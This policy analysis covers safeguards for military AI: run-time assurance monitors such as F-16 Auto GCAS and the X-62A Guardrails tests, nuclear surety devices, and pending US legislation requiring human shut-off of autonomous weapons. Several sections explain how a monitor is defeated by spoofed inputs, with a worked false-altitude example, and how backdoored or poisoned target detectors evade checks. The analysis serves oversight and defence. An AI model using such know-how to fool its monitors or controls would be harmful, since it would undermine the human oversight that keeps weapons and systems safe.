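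The Pentagon has a chance to impose standards on Maven. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record, with a formal place in the budget, by the end of September. But the models are changing quickly. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon was about to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, and that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on its general AI portal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A test that found no backdoor in one company's model doesn't show that its replacement is safe, so a purchasing standard should require new tests after each change of model.

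*Mind the Gap* (2024) goes further and concludes that armed forces may need to insulate their systems from commercial models altogether. This would remove the danger from poisoned web pages, but a model trained only on vetted text would probably be much less capable. The Pentagon is also short of secure computing power, as James Mazol, one of its officials, told the conference Harper covered. For now it seems more realistic to assume that any commercial model might contain a backdoor and to restrict what it can do without a separate check.

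Outsiders will struggle to tell whether any of this happens. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November on President Trump's orders, and that experts urged it to publish as much as it used to.

Training is the cheapest of these measures and probably the weakest if it consists only of warnings. IAPS wants operators, commanders and technical staff to learn how such systems fail. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that this training would have to go well beyond the basics. Practice may work better than lectures. An army could plant false reports in its own exercises, without telling the staff which ones, and count how many reach the officer and how many the officer approves. This would keep people alert and test the claim that a human is in control.

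## Run-time safety monitors: automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Run-time assurance uses a simple, verified monitor to override a complex controller when the controller is about to cross a safety limit, whether the cause is an enemy, a coding error or a pilot who has fainted. The monitor does not need to recognise corruption, whereas an approving officer or a filter for poisoned images can stop corruption only by recognising it. The best-known military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in September 2014.

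Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

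### How run-time assurance works

The design has four parts:

- **Primary controller.** It does the actual job, such as flying the aircraft. It may be a person, ordinary software or a neural network, and nobody has verified that it always stays within safe limits.
- **Monitor.** It checks the aircraft's state and the primary controller's commands for a coming breach of a limit.
- **Backup controller.** It computes a safe response, often a fixed manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
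- **Switch.** It sends either the primary controller's command or the backup's to the aircraft.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, so it must test whether the backup could still rescue the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time.

Let x be the aircraft's state, including its position, speed and attitude. Let A be the set of states that break no limit, and let b(x, t) be the state the aircraft would reach after t seconds under the backup, starting from x. Let R be a set of states within A where the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as level flight at a safe height. If the monitor looks T seconds ahead, then x belongs to the safe set S when:

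b(x, t) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and b(x, T) ∈ R

When the primary controller proposes a command, the monitor predicts the next state, x′. The switch then follows this rule:

if x′ ∈ S, carry out the command; otherwise, carry out the backup's command

An aircraft that starts in S can never leave it, because the switch accepts only commands that keep the aircraft in S, and whenever it rejects one, the backup can still recover the aircraft. This holds however the primary controller chooses its commands, even if an enemy has rewritten the controller, provided that the monitor measures x correctly, its model of the aircraft is accurate and the backup works.

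Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again each time they update the controller, and verifying it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. The backup can also be much simpler than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes the same design for controllers built on large general-purpose AI models, requires the backup only to maintain or recover safety. A drone's backup might only be able to circle and land, which is far easier to check than the ability to find tanks.

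Hobbs and colleagues warn that the design adds parts that can fail and gives an intruder more to attack. They advise against it where a simple controller would do the whole job.

### Auto GCAS step by step

Auto GCAS normally guards a human pilot, but it follows the same rule:

1. The system locates the jet over a stored map of the terrain. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as combining GPS data with digital terrain data.
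2. It predicts the path the jet would take if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It compares that path with the height of the ground ahead, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre.
5. It returns control as soon as the jet is on course to clear the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose its protection.

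To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the crew on the final test flight flew low to check for "nuisance fly-ups" and flew the kinds of path that had led to F-16 crashes. In an early version described by FlightGlobal, the pilot chose a minimum height for each mission. The fielded system has a normal setting and a setting for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

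### Service record and gaps

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The F-16 totals probably differ because the organisations counted at different times.

Some of the pilots might have recovered without the system, but the unconscious ones almost certainly could not have. Popular Science reported two such cases over Nevada within six months. In one, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet.

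The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those. The 98% figure is an estimate of what the system can do, not a success rate measured in service. A count of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups and failures to act.

Auto GCAS is designed not to act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain the last exception by noting that, with a faulty navigation unit, the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

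In December 2023 an F-16 crashed in bad weather near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments. Whatever Auto GCAS did on that flight, any monitor that takes its position from the same unit would stop being useful when the pilot most needed it.

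Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 version of the system as "actively being expanded and upgraded".

### A false altitude defeats the monitor

A simplified example shows how much depends on the monitor's measurements. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second over flat ground. Its backup can slow the descent by 40 metres per second squared, roughly what a 5g pull with level wings achieves after gravity. If v is the rate of descent, a the deceleration and τ the delay before the manoeuvre takes effect, the height needed is:

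height needed = v²/(2a) + vτ

The first term is 150²/80, or about 281 metres. A half-second delay adds 75 metres, so the monitor must act at about 356 metres. This calculation leaves out the time a real jet needs to roll and the curve of its path.

If an enemy makes the measured altitude too high, the monitor still acts when the reading is 356 metres, but the aircraft is actually lower.

| Error in measured altitude | True height when the monitor acts | Rate of descent at the ground |
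|---|---|---|
| None | 356 m | 0 |
| 50 m too high | 306 m | 63 m/s |
| 100 m too high | 256 m | 89 m/s |
| 400 m too high | It does not act in time | 150 m/s |

If the monitor overestimates height by 400 metres, the aircraft hits the ground while the monitor still reads 400 metres, which is 44 metres above the height at which it would act. This happens even though the switching rule and the backup both work as designed. Without a buffer, even an error of 50 metres is fatal.

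A 400-metre buffer would prevent the crash, but the monitor would then interrupt every such dive at 756 metres, which pilots who train at low level would not accept. An enemy could also make the altitude read 400 metres too low. An aircraft flying level at 300 metres would then appear to be 100 metres underground, and repeated needless fly-ups may lead the pilot to switch the monitor off.

A monitor therefore protects against a corrupted controller only if its inputs are independent of the controller's. If both use one GPS receiver, false navigation signals give both the wrong position. A corrupted terrain map would do similar damage, since the monitor would not avoid a hill missing from the map. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study of a version for small civil aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) call for functional independence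 between the autopilot and the collision-avoidance components and for careful management of the terrain database. A radar altimeter, which times radio echoes from the ground, would provide another check on height.

Two of Auto GCAS's design choices suit a human pilot better than a corrupted machine. It stands down when its inputs fail, because an alert pilot can usually still fly the aircraft. On an uncrewed aircraft with a corrupted controller, standing down would leave the enemy's software in control, and the enemy might trigger this just by making the inputs look faulty. Auto GCAS also returns control quickly, because a pilot who fainted will usually wake up. Corrupted software stays corrupted, so an uncrewed aircraft might do better with a latched design, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

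### Monitors on AI-flown aircraft

The Air Force already uses run-time monitors when it lets AI fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. SpaceWar reported that four teams flew different AI agents on the aircraft.

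The old safety system was useful because the new software kept changing, and verifying the AI agents from scratch after every change would have been impractical. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The AI then flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour.

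When a safety trip activates, it switches off the experimental controller and restores the aircraft's normal handling, so the backup is partly a human pilot. The Air Force has also kept a pilot aboard for later work. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that test pilots could, if necessary, disengage an AI built to evade missiles. An uncrewed combat drone would need software that can take over where these pilots do now.

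Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, planned such software for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. They note that conventional testing of autonomous controllers might take hundreds of billions of hours. Their monitor would instead change any command that risked a collision or took the aircraft out of its permitted area to the closest safe one, which interferes less than switching to a fixed manoeuvre. The safety trips and a human pilot would remain as further protection.

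The team also examined how commands could cause accidents. A command from either the monitor or the network can be wrong for the situation, missing, too early or late, or too long or short. The false altitude in the example above makes a correct command come too late.

Engineers have since flown a related monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

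command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the set's edge. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. In one test, the monitor had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it had to keep the jet out of a restricted area, limit g-forces, or do several of these at once.

The pilot tried to break the limits, at times banking hard towards the restricted area. Guardrails completed all 14 test points and kept the jet within its height and area limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the monitor sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

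AI did not fly the aircraft in these tests, but a pilot trying to break the rules is a good substitute for a corrupted controller. The pilot did not falsify the monitor's inputs, so the tests provide little evidence about an enemy who can. Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest that further limits could help prevent them. An enemy who controlled the primary software would look for dangerous quantities like this that nobody had thought to limit.

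### Borders, deadlines and no-fire areas

The same method can enforce the time and area limits in Directive 3000.09, even on a weapon with a poisoned target detector. The monitor needs no radio link, so it still works when jamming prevents a human from shutting the weapon off.

For a border, the monitor has to leave room to turn. At speed V and bank angle θ, with gravity g, an aircraft in a level turn follows a circle of radius:

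r = V²/(g tan θ)

At a 45-degree bank, a drone flying at 50 metres per second has a turning radius of about 255 metres, so if it is heading straight for a border, it must begin turning at least that far away. At 200 metres per second, the distance is about 4.1 kilometres, so a fast aircraft needs a much wider buffer. Wind and the time needed to bank add to both figures.

A deadline needs a similar margin. If a munition may attack for 40 minutes and needs 30 seconds to reach its target, the monitor must block any attack that begins after 39 minutes and 30 seconds. To enforce a no-fire area around a hospital, the monitor has to check both where the aircraft is and where the weapon will land, allowing for blast and aiming error.

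The formal rule also requires designers to specify what a weapon does after breaking off, which the directive leaves open. The set R must contain states where the weapon can remain safely. A loitering munition can circle only while its fuel lasts, so it also needs a harmless place to come down, and the monitor must act while that place is still within reach. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar look-ahead check for self-driving cars, which tests whether a high-level command still allows the car to complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

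Limits can conflict. For example, a drone about to hit a mountain might be able to escape only by crossing a border. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes a system that deals with the most urgent danger first and may break another limit in doing so. A monitor that considers all the limits together might find a manoeuvre that breaks none of them, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

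### Why a monitor cannot identify a lawful target

A simple program can compare height, time or distance from a border with a limit, but no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. The law of war also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and they may be in the same place and uniform as a minute earlier, when attacking them was still lawful.

The backup would usually be easy to build, since it only has to hold fire, but the monitor would be difficult. To recognise a surrender, it would need its own image-recognition model, about as complex as the detector it monitored and vulnerable to the same poisoning and adversarial patches. Engineers could not verify that model the way they can verify a comparison between two heights.

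Civilian software has a similar problem. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that AI agents try to make to cloud computing systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent". An independent image-recognition model could likewise catch some of a weapon's mistakes, but it would not provide the guarantee that makes run-time assurance attractive.

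Commanders can turn part of the legal question into one of location by drawing no-fire areas around places where they expect civilians. A monitor can enforce those areas even if the detector is corrupted, as long as its own position data is accurate. A no-fire area around a depot would protect the buses parked there, but not a bus that had driven out onto the road.

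## Nuclear weapons: positive control in its strictest form

A simple monitor cannot identify civilians, but checking a code is easy enough for a lock. American nuclear weapons do not choose their own targets, so their designers only have to make sure that a weapon works when the president has ordered its use. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the department limits the chance of a nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In a credible accident, such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

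The two halves of the rule conflict because every safety device is another part that has to open before the weapon can work. If a weapon has five safety devices and each opens correctly 99.9% of the time, all five will open 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). The department therefore treats reliability, the chance that the weapon works as designed, separately from safety, which depends on how the weapon fails.

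### Codes and the two-person rule

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The earliest weapon locks were mechanical, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the coded links to the early 1960s. Without the code, neither a thief nor an officer with custody of the weapon can simply set it off. Some weapons also have an active protection system, which destroys critical components if it detects tampering.

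The crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers need a code sent from outside before they can use their weapons. If an enemy cuts their communications, no code arrives and they cannot use them. Submarines got this protection late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) dates the completion of coded controls on them to 1996 or 1997. The usual explanation is that a submerged crew might lose contact in a war, and the navy gave priority to ensuring that the weapons would always work when needed.

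Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against one disloyal or confused person, but it fails if the two conspire or if the same false information deceives them both. Because the rule is a procedure, its failure does not disable the weapon.

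### What happens when the weapon is damaged

Codes do not prevent a crash from detonating a bomb. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell out. One came down by parachute with little damage and the other broke apart when it hit the ground, but neither exploded. Donnell (2011), an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* why such accidents changed weapon design.

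An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of the intended flight, such as a missile's acceleration. This makes a weapon safe in storage or on a truck, but a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose. Tests also showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could let electricity through, although engineers had assumed that damage would turn a weapon into a dud.

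Sandia's engineers responded by enclosing the parts needed for a nuclear detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, with switches called stronglinks as the only gateways. Modern weapons need two independent stronglinks. One passes energy only after receiving a signal that represents human intent. The weapon cannot store this signal, and a person has to enter it. The other stronglink needs a signal that represents the correct trajectory. Each signal is a complex pattern that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position.

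A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. Designers therefore add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a fairly low level of heat or other stress. For every accident, the design has to satisfy:

time at which the weaklink fails < time at which the barrier or a stronglink fails

Ideally the weaklink sits beside the stronglink, so that both get equally hot. The order of failure then depends on physical properties such as melting points, so engineers don't have to predict each accident in detail.

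The weaklink is the clearest fail-safe of these measures, because its failure permanently disables the weapon. Permissive action links and stronglinks keep the weapon inert unless they receive the right signal. An environmental sensor does the same, except in an accident that resembles a flight.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried more about "always". Its fail-deadly system, Perimeter, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the leadership. Histories that draw on interviews with Soviet officers and designers describe roughly this sequence:

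1. The leadership activates the system during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew can fire command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

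A person therefore remained in the sequence. But a loss of contact, which keeps an American missile in its silo, helped to authorise a launch. During a crisis, an attacker who falsified the sensor readings and cut the communications could have created the conditions for a launch without any explosion. The attacker would still have had to deceive the crew, who might have wondered why they had felt no shock. A drone's return-home routine has the same weakness, because an attacker can trigger it by cutting communications.

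Perimeter arguably made war less likely. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. That benefit depended on the system being hard to fool, which outsiders cannot check. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, which limited its value as a deterrent.

### Rules on AI in launch decisions

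No government has publicly proposed handing the launch decision to AI, and several have promised not to. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France agreed on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, as War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* recounts. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

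The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. It is unclear how firmly the promise still holds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new review and considered the 2018 review sufficient. That review predates Biden's promise.

Congress wrote a narrower version into the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The clause, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section contains no ban, penalty or reporting duty. It protects the step from the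 president's decision to the weapon, but doesn't require a person to check the information behind that decision. It also encourages the use of AI to strengthen early-warning networks, while urging care that AI doesn't make strategic systems easier to compromise.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes them as agreeing that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. According to the less specific White House summary, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders, but it created no means of verification, and neither side could easily inspect the other's command software.

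Congress is considering a stricter rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, approved in June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban AI in nuclear targeting. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate versions of the wider act released in early December still differed, so the ban is not yet law.

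### A human decision based on a false warning

A president could comply with the Senate's ban and still launch because corrupted software had reported an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that a US president might have less than 20 minutes after a launch is detected to decide whether to retaliate. It adds that AI warning systems may fail in a real crisis because no real-world data from nuclear conflict exists to train them on.

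False warnings have happened without AI. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false, partly because he distrusted the new system and expected a real attack to be much larger.

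The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from AI, argued that people would be unlikely to challenge an AI system that reported a launch, whether or not it was right. The effect of human approval on the risk is easy to write down:

chance of a mistaken launch = chance of a false warning × chance that people act on it

If people acted on nine out of ten false warnings, requiring their approval would remove only a tenth of the danger. The institute's claim is probably too strong for trained warning officers, given how they handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. But Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system was new, and people check software less once it has proved reliable.

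A rival nuclear power that corrupted a U.S. warning system would more likely want it to miss a real attack than to raise a false alarm, since it has little to gain from making the United States believe that the rival is attacking. A false alarm would be more useful to a terrorist group or a third country that hoped to start a war between two others. Human control of the launch decision gives some protection against a false alarm but none against a missed attack, since nobody would know there was a decision to make.

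A proposal published in War on the Rocks would go beyond promises of human oversight and set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for civil nuclear safety. The Pentagon already sets such limits for warheads, so extending them to command systems is a natural step. Compliance would be much harder to prove, because an intruder in a warning network looks for weaknesses, and engineers can't estimate that risk the way they estimate how often lightning will imitate a stronglink's signal.

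None of this rules out AI elsewhere in the nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could make these forces safer and more efficient in areas such as planning and predictive maintenance. A mistaken maintenance forecast is less dangerous than a mistaken warning because engineers have days to check it.

### The failsafe reviews

The United States has twice commissioned outsiders to look for weaknesses in its whole nuclear system. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the first review, which reported in 1992. The government has published only a redacted version of the report. The review's best-documented result is the coded controls on submarines.

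The committee also studied devices that would destroy a nuclear weapon after launch, the equivalent of recalling a drone. Such a device would let a president stop a mistaken launch, but an enemy who learned how to trigger it could also stop a deliberate one. According to NTI, little is public about what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on its recommendations.

Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes its scope as nuclear weapons, their command systems and the systems that detect and assess an attack. One aim was to prevent the mistaken use of a weapon after a false warning. The review therefore covered the information used in a launch decision, which section 1638 and the Senate's ban do not address.

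None of the review's findings are public, and sources disagree about whether Congress was briefed. Berghofer (2025), of the European Leadership Network, wrote in *Guarding the unthinkable* that the review ended shortly before President Trump returned to office and that Congress had presumably not yet received a briefing. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress did receive one. NTI is more likely to be right, since it worked with Congress to bring the review about and Berghofer was making an assumption. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers examined AI closely. In *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, NTI explains that it now wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review that examines AI closely.

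### How much of this would work for drones

The United States has only a few thousand nuclear warheads, so it can guard each one. An army that uses up thousands of attack drones a week cannot post two screened people beside every drone. But all drones of one type may run the same software, and there are far fewer software updates than drones. An army could require two people from separate offices to approve each training set and each update, and build its drones to reject any file without both signatures. This would make it harder for a disloyal contractor to tamper with the data or software, but it would not help if both approvers believed that a poisoned public dataset was clean.

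The weaklink may transfer to autonomous weapons better than any other nuclear safety device. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop attacking after a set time, but corrupted software might not enforce that limit. Some landmines already rely on a battery instead, and cannot detonate once it runs down. If a loitering munition's warhead depended on a separate, short-lived battery, it would also be unable to detonate after the battery ran down, whatever the software did, though the munition could still strike civilians before then.

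The safety standard is harder to transfer to AI. If a weapon passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure, and an enemy could still make the result irrelevant by choosing different conditions. Nuclear engineers have the same problem. Donnell writes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety, so they build it in with materials whose properties, such as melting point, they understand. A neural network has no comparable physical property that determines whether it will label a bus as a missile launcher.

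Even a low failure rate means many failures when an army flies many drones. If it flew a million attack drones a year and one flight in 10,000 ended in an unintended engagement, it would have 100 such engagements a year.

Codes also provide less protection when a weapon chooses its own target. A permissive action link verifies that someone with authority has released the weapon. With a nuclear missile, that person's order also determines the target. But a drone with a poisoned detector can still strike a bus after an authenticated release. An officer could enter a separate code for each target, but only with a working link and enough time. A drone defending a convoy may have only seconds, compared with the hours a nuclear submarine can wait for its order.

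Failing inert should in one respect be easier to accept for drones than for nuclear weapons, because an army loses little when a single cheap drone does nothing. But jamming can cut off every drone in an area at once, which gives commanders a reason to launch drones already authorized to attack. The designers of the stronglink ruled this out for nuclear weapons by requiring a person to enter the signal of human intent instead of storing it in the weapon.

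## The Senate's 2026 fail-safe clause and the case for human shut-off

In June 2026 two US Senate bills proposed letting people take control of an autonomous weapon when an enemy interferes with it. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), followed on 15 June with much of the same wording. Kelly added the provision to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text also draws heavily on a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it.

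### What the clause requires

Both bills call for "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an autonomous system is working badly or an enemy jams, spoofs or otherwise attacks it. Operators must also be able to supervise a weapon during its mission and to "intervene in or terminate the use of force".

Two qualifiers weaken these duties. The Pentagon would have to fulfil them only "to the maximum extent practicable", and each applies only "when appropriate given system design". The second is more serious because the designers' own choices could determine whether a duty applies. For example, a company that builds a munition without a radio could argue that manual control is not appropriate for it.

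Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate committee's bill also requires operators to retain "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. This rule is firmer than the fail-safe clause because it has neither of that clause's qualifiers. A munition without a radio might therefore comply with the fail-safe clause and still break this rule, though Pentagon lawyers would probably argue that the qualifiers apply to both.

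The bills differ on who would check compliance. Kelly's bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified it. An independent red team would first have to attack the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming and spoofing. The committee's bill would give the review to the under secretary for research and engineering, or another official chosen by the defence secretary, and leave the director's office responsible for tests against adaptive adversaries. That office may struggle even with this smaller role. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

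Under the committee's bill, an approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". That is sensible for a drone with a new wing, but risky if officials count a drone with a retrained target detector as a variant, because an enemy can plant a backdoor during retraining.

### Exceptions and the incident repository

The committee's bill is broader than Directive 3000.09 in one respect. It covers AI that helps validate a target or supports the decision to engage one with lethal force, so it would apply to much of the targeting software at command posts.

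But it exempts several kinds of weapon, including supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that home in on a target an operator has individually designated. Its definition of an autonomous weapon leaves a wider gap, since using terminal guidance to find "a target class designated by a human operator" does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A weapon sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive but might not be under the committee's definition, depending on how much of the flight counts as terminal guidance. Armies add such guidance mainly because of jamming, so the fail-safe clause might not cover many of the weapons most likely to need it.

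The committee also wrote that the section should not prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-dependent weapons in a crisis or war, and that it was "temporary in nature" until the technology matures. The committee set no expiry date and no test for when the technology is mature. A defence secretary could cite the wartime sentence to field a weapon before anyone had finished checking its manual controls.

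Both bills would create a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems pilots and controllers use to report aviation hazards. Units would have to report malfunctions, near misses and any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

Pooling reports can expose a flaw that a single unit is unlikely to notice. Suppose a corrupted detector picks a wrong target on one mission in 1,000. A unit that flies 100 missions has about a 90% chance of never seeing the error (0.999¹⁰⁰). Fifty such units fly 5,000 missions and should see it about five times. The repository would work less well for missed targets, because operators would have nothing to report, and it would be useless against a backdoor that the enemy had not yet triggered.

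### The House version and the bill's status

The House took a looser approach. Section 1524 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as its armed services committee reported it in June, would give the Pentagon one year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The updated policies would have to cover software that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. They would also have to include "realistic and combat-effective requirements" for operator intervention and override.

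The House text does not mention jamming or spoofing in that section and leaves the Pentagon to decide what a realistic override is. This has some merit, because a drone boat and a missile battery need different controls, and engineers can revise a policy faster than Congress can amend a law. But the department could comply with a policy that demands very little. The House bill does require reports to Congress every six months until the end of 2032 on which systems the department has approved, restricted or suspended, so members would at least see the results.

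The House passed its bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the final act. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both bills. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the June wording of the fail-safe clause, and the act was not yet law.

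### One flaw in many weapons

Paul Scharre made the best-known argument for such a clause in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

Scharre starts from the premise that complex software will sometimes fail in ways its makers did not foresee, and that an enemy can cause such failures by hacking a weapon or manipulating its behaviour. A person who chooses each target can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon may continue until it runs out of ammunition or someone intervenes. Other weapons of the same type run the same software, so the failure may occur in all of them at once. The worst case for the army that owns them is what Scharre calls "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack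 their own side.

One of Scharre's examples is the Patriot air-defence system. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The supervising crews did not prevent these mistakes, but each battery stopped after one aircraft. A fully autonomous network with the same fault might have fired at every aircraft that looked similar.

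A simple formula captures the argument:

harm = N × r × t

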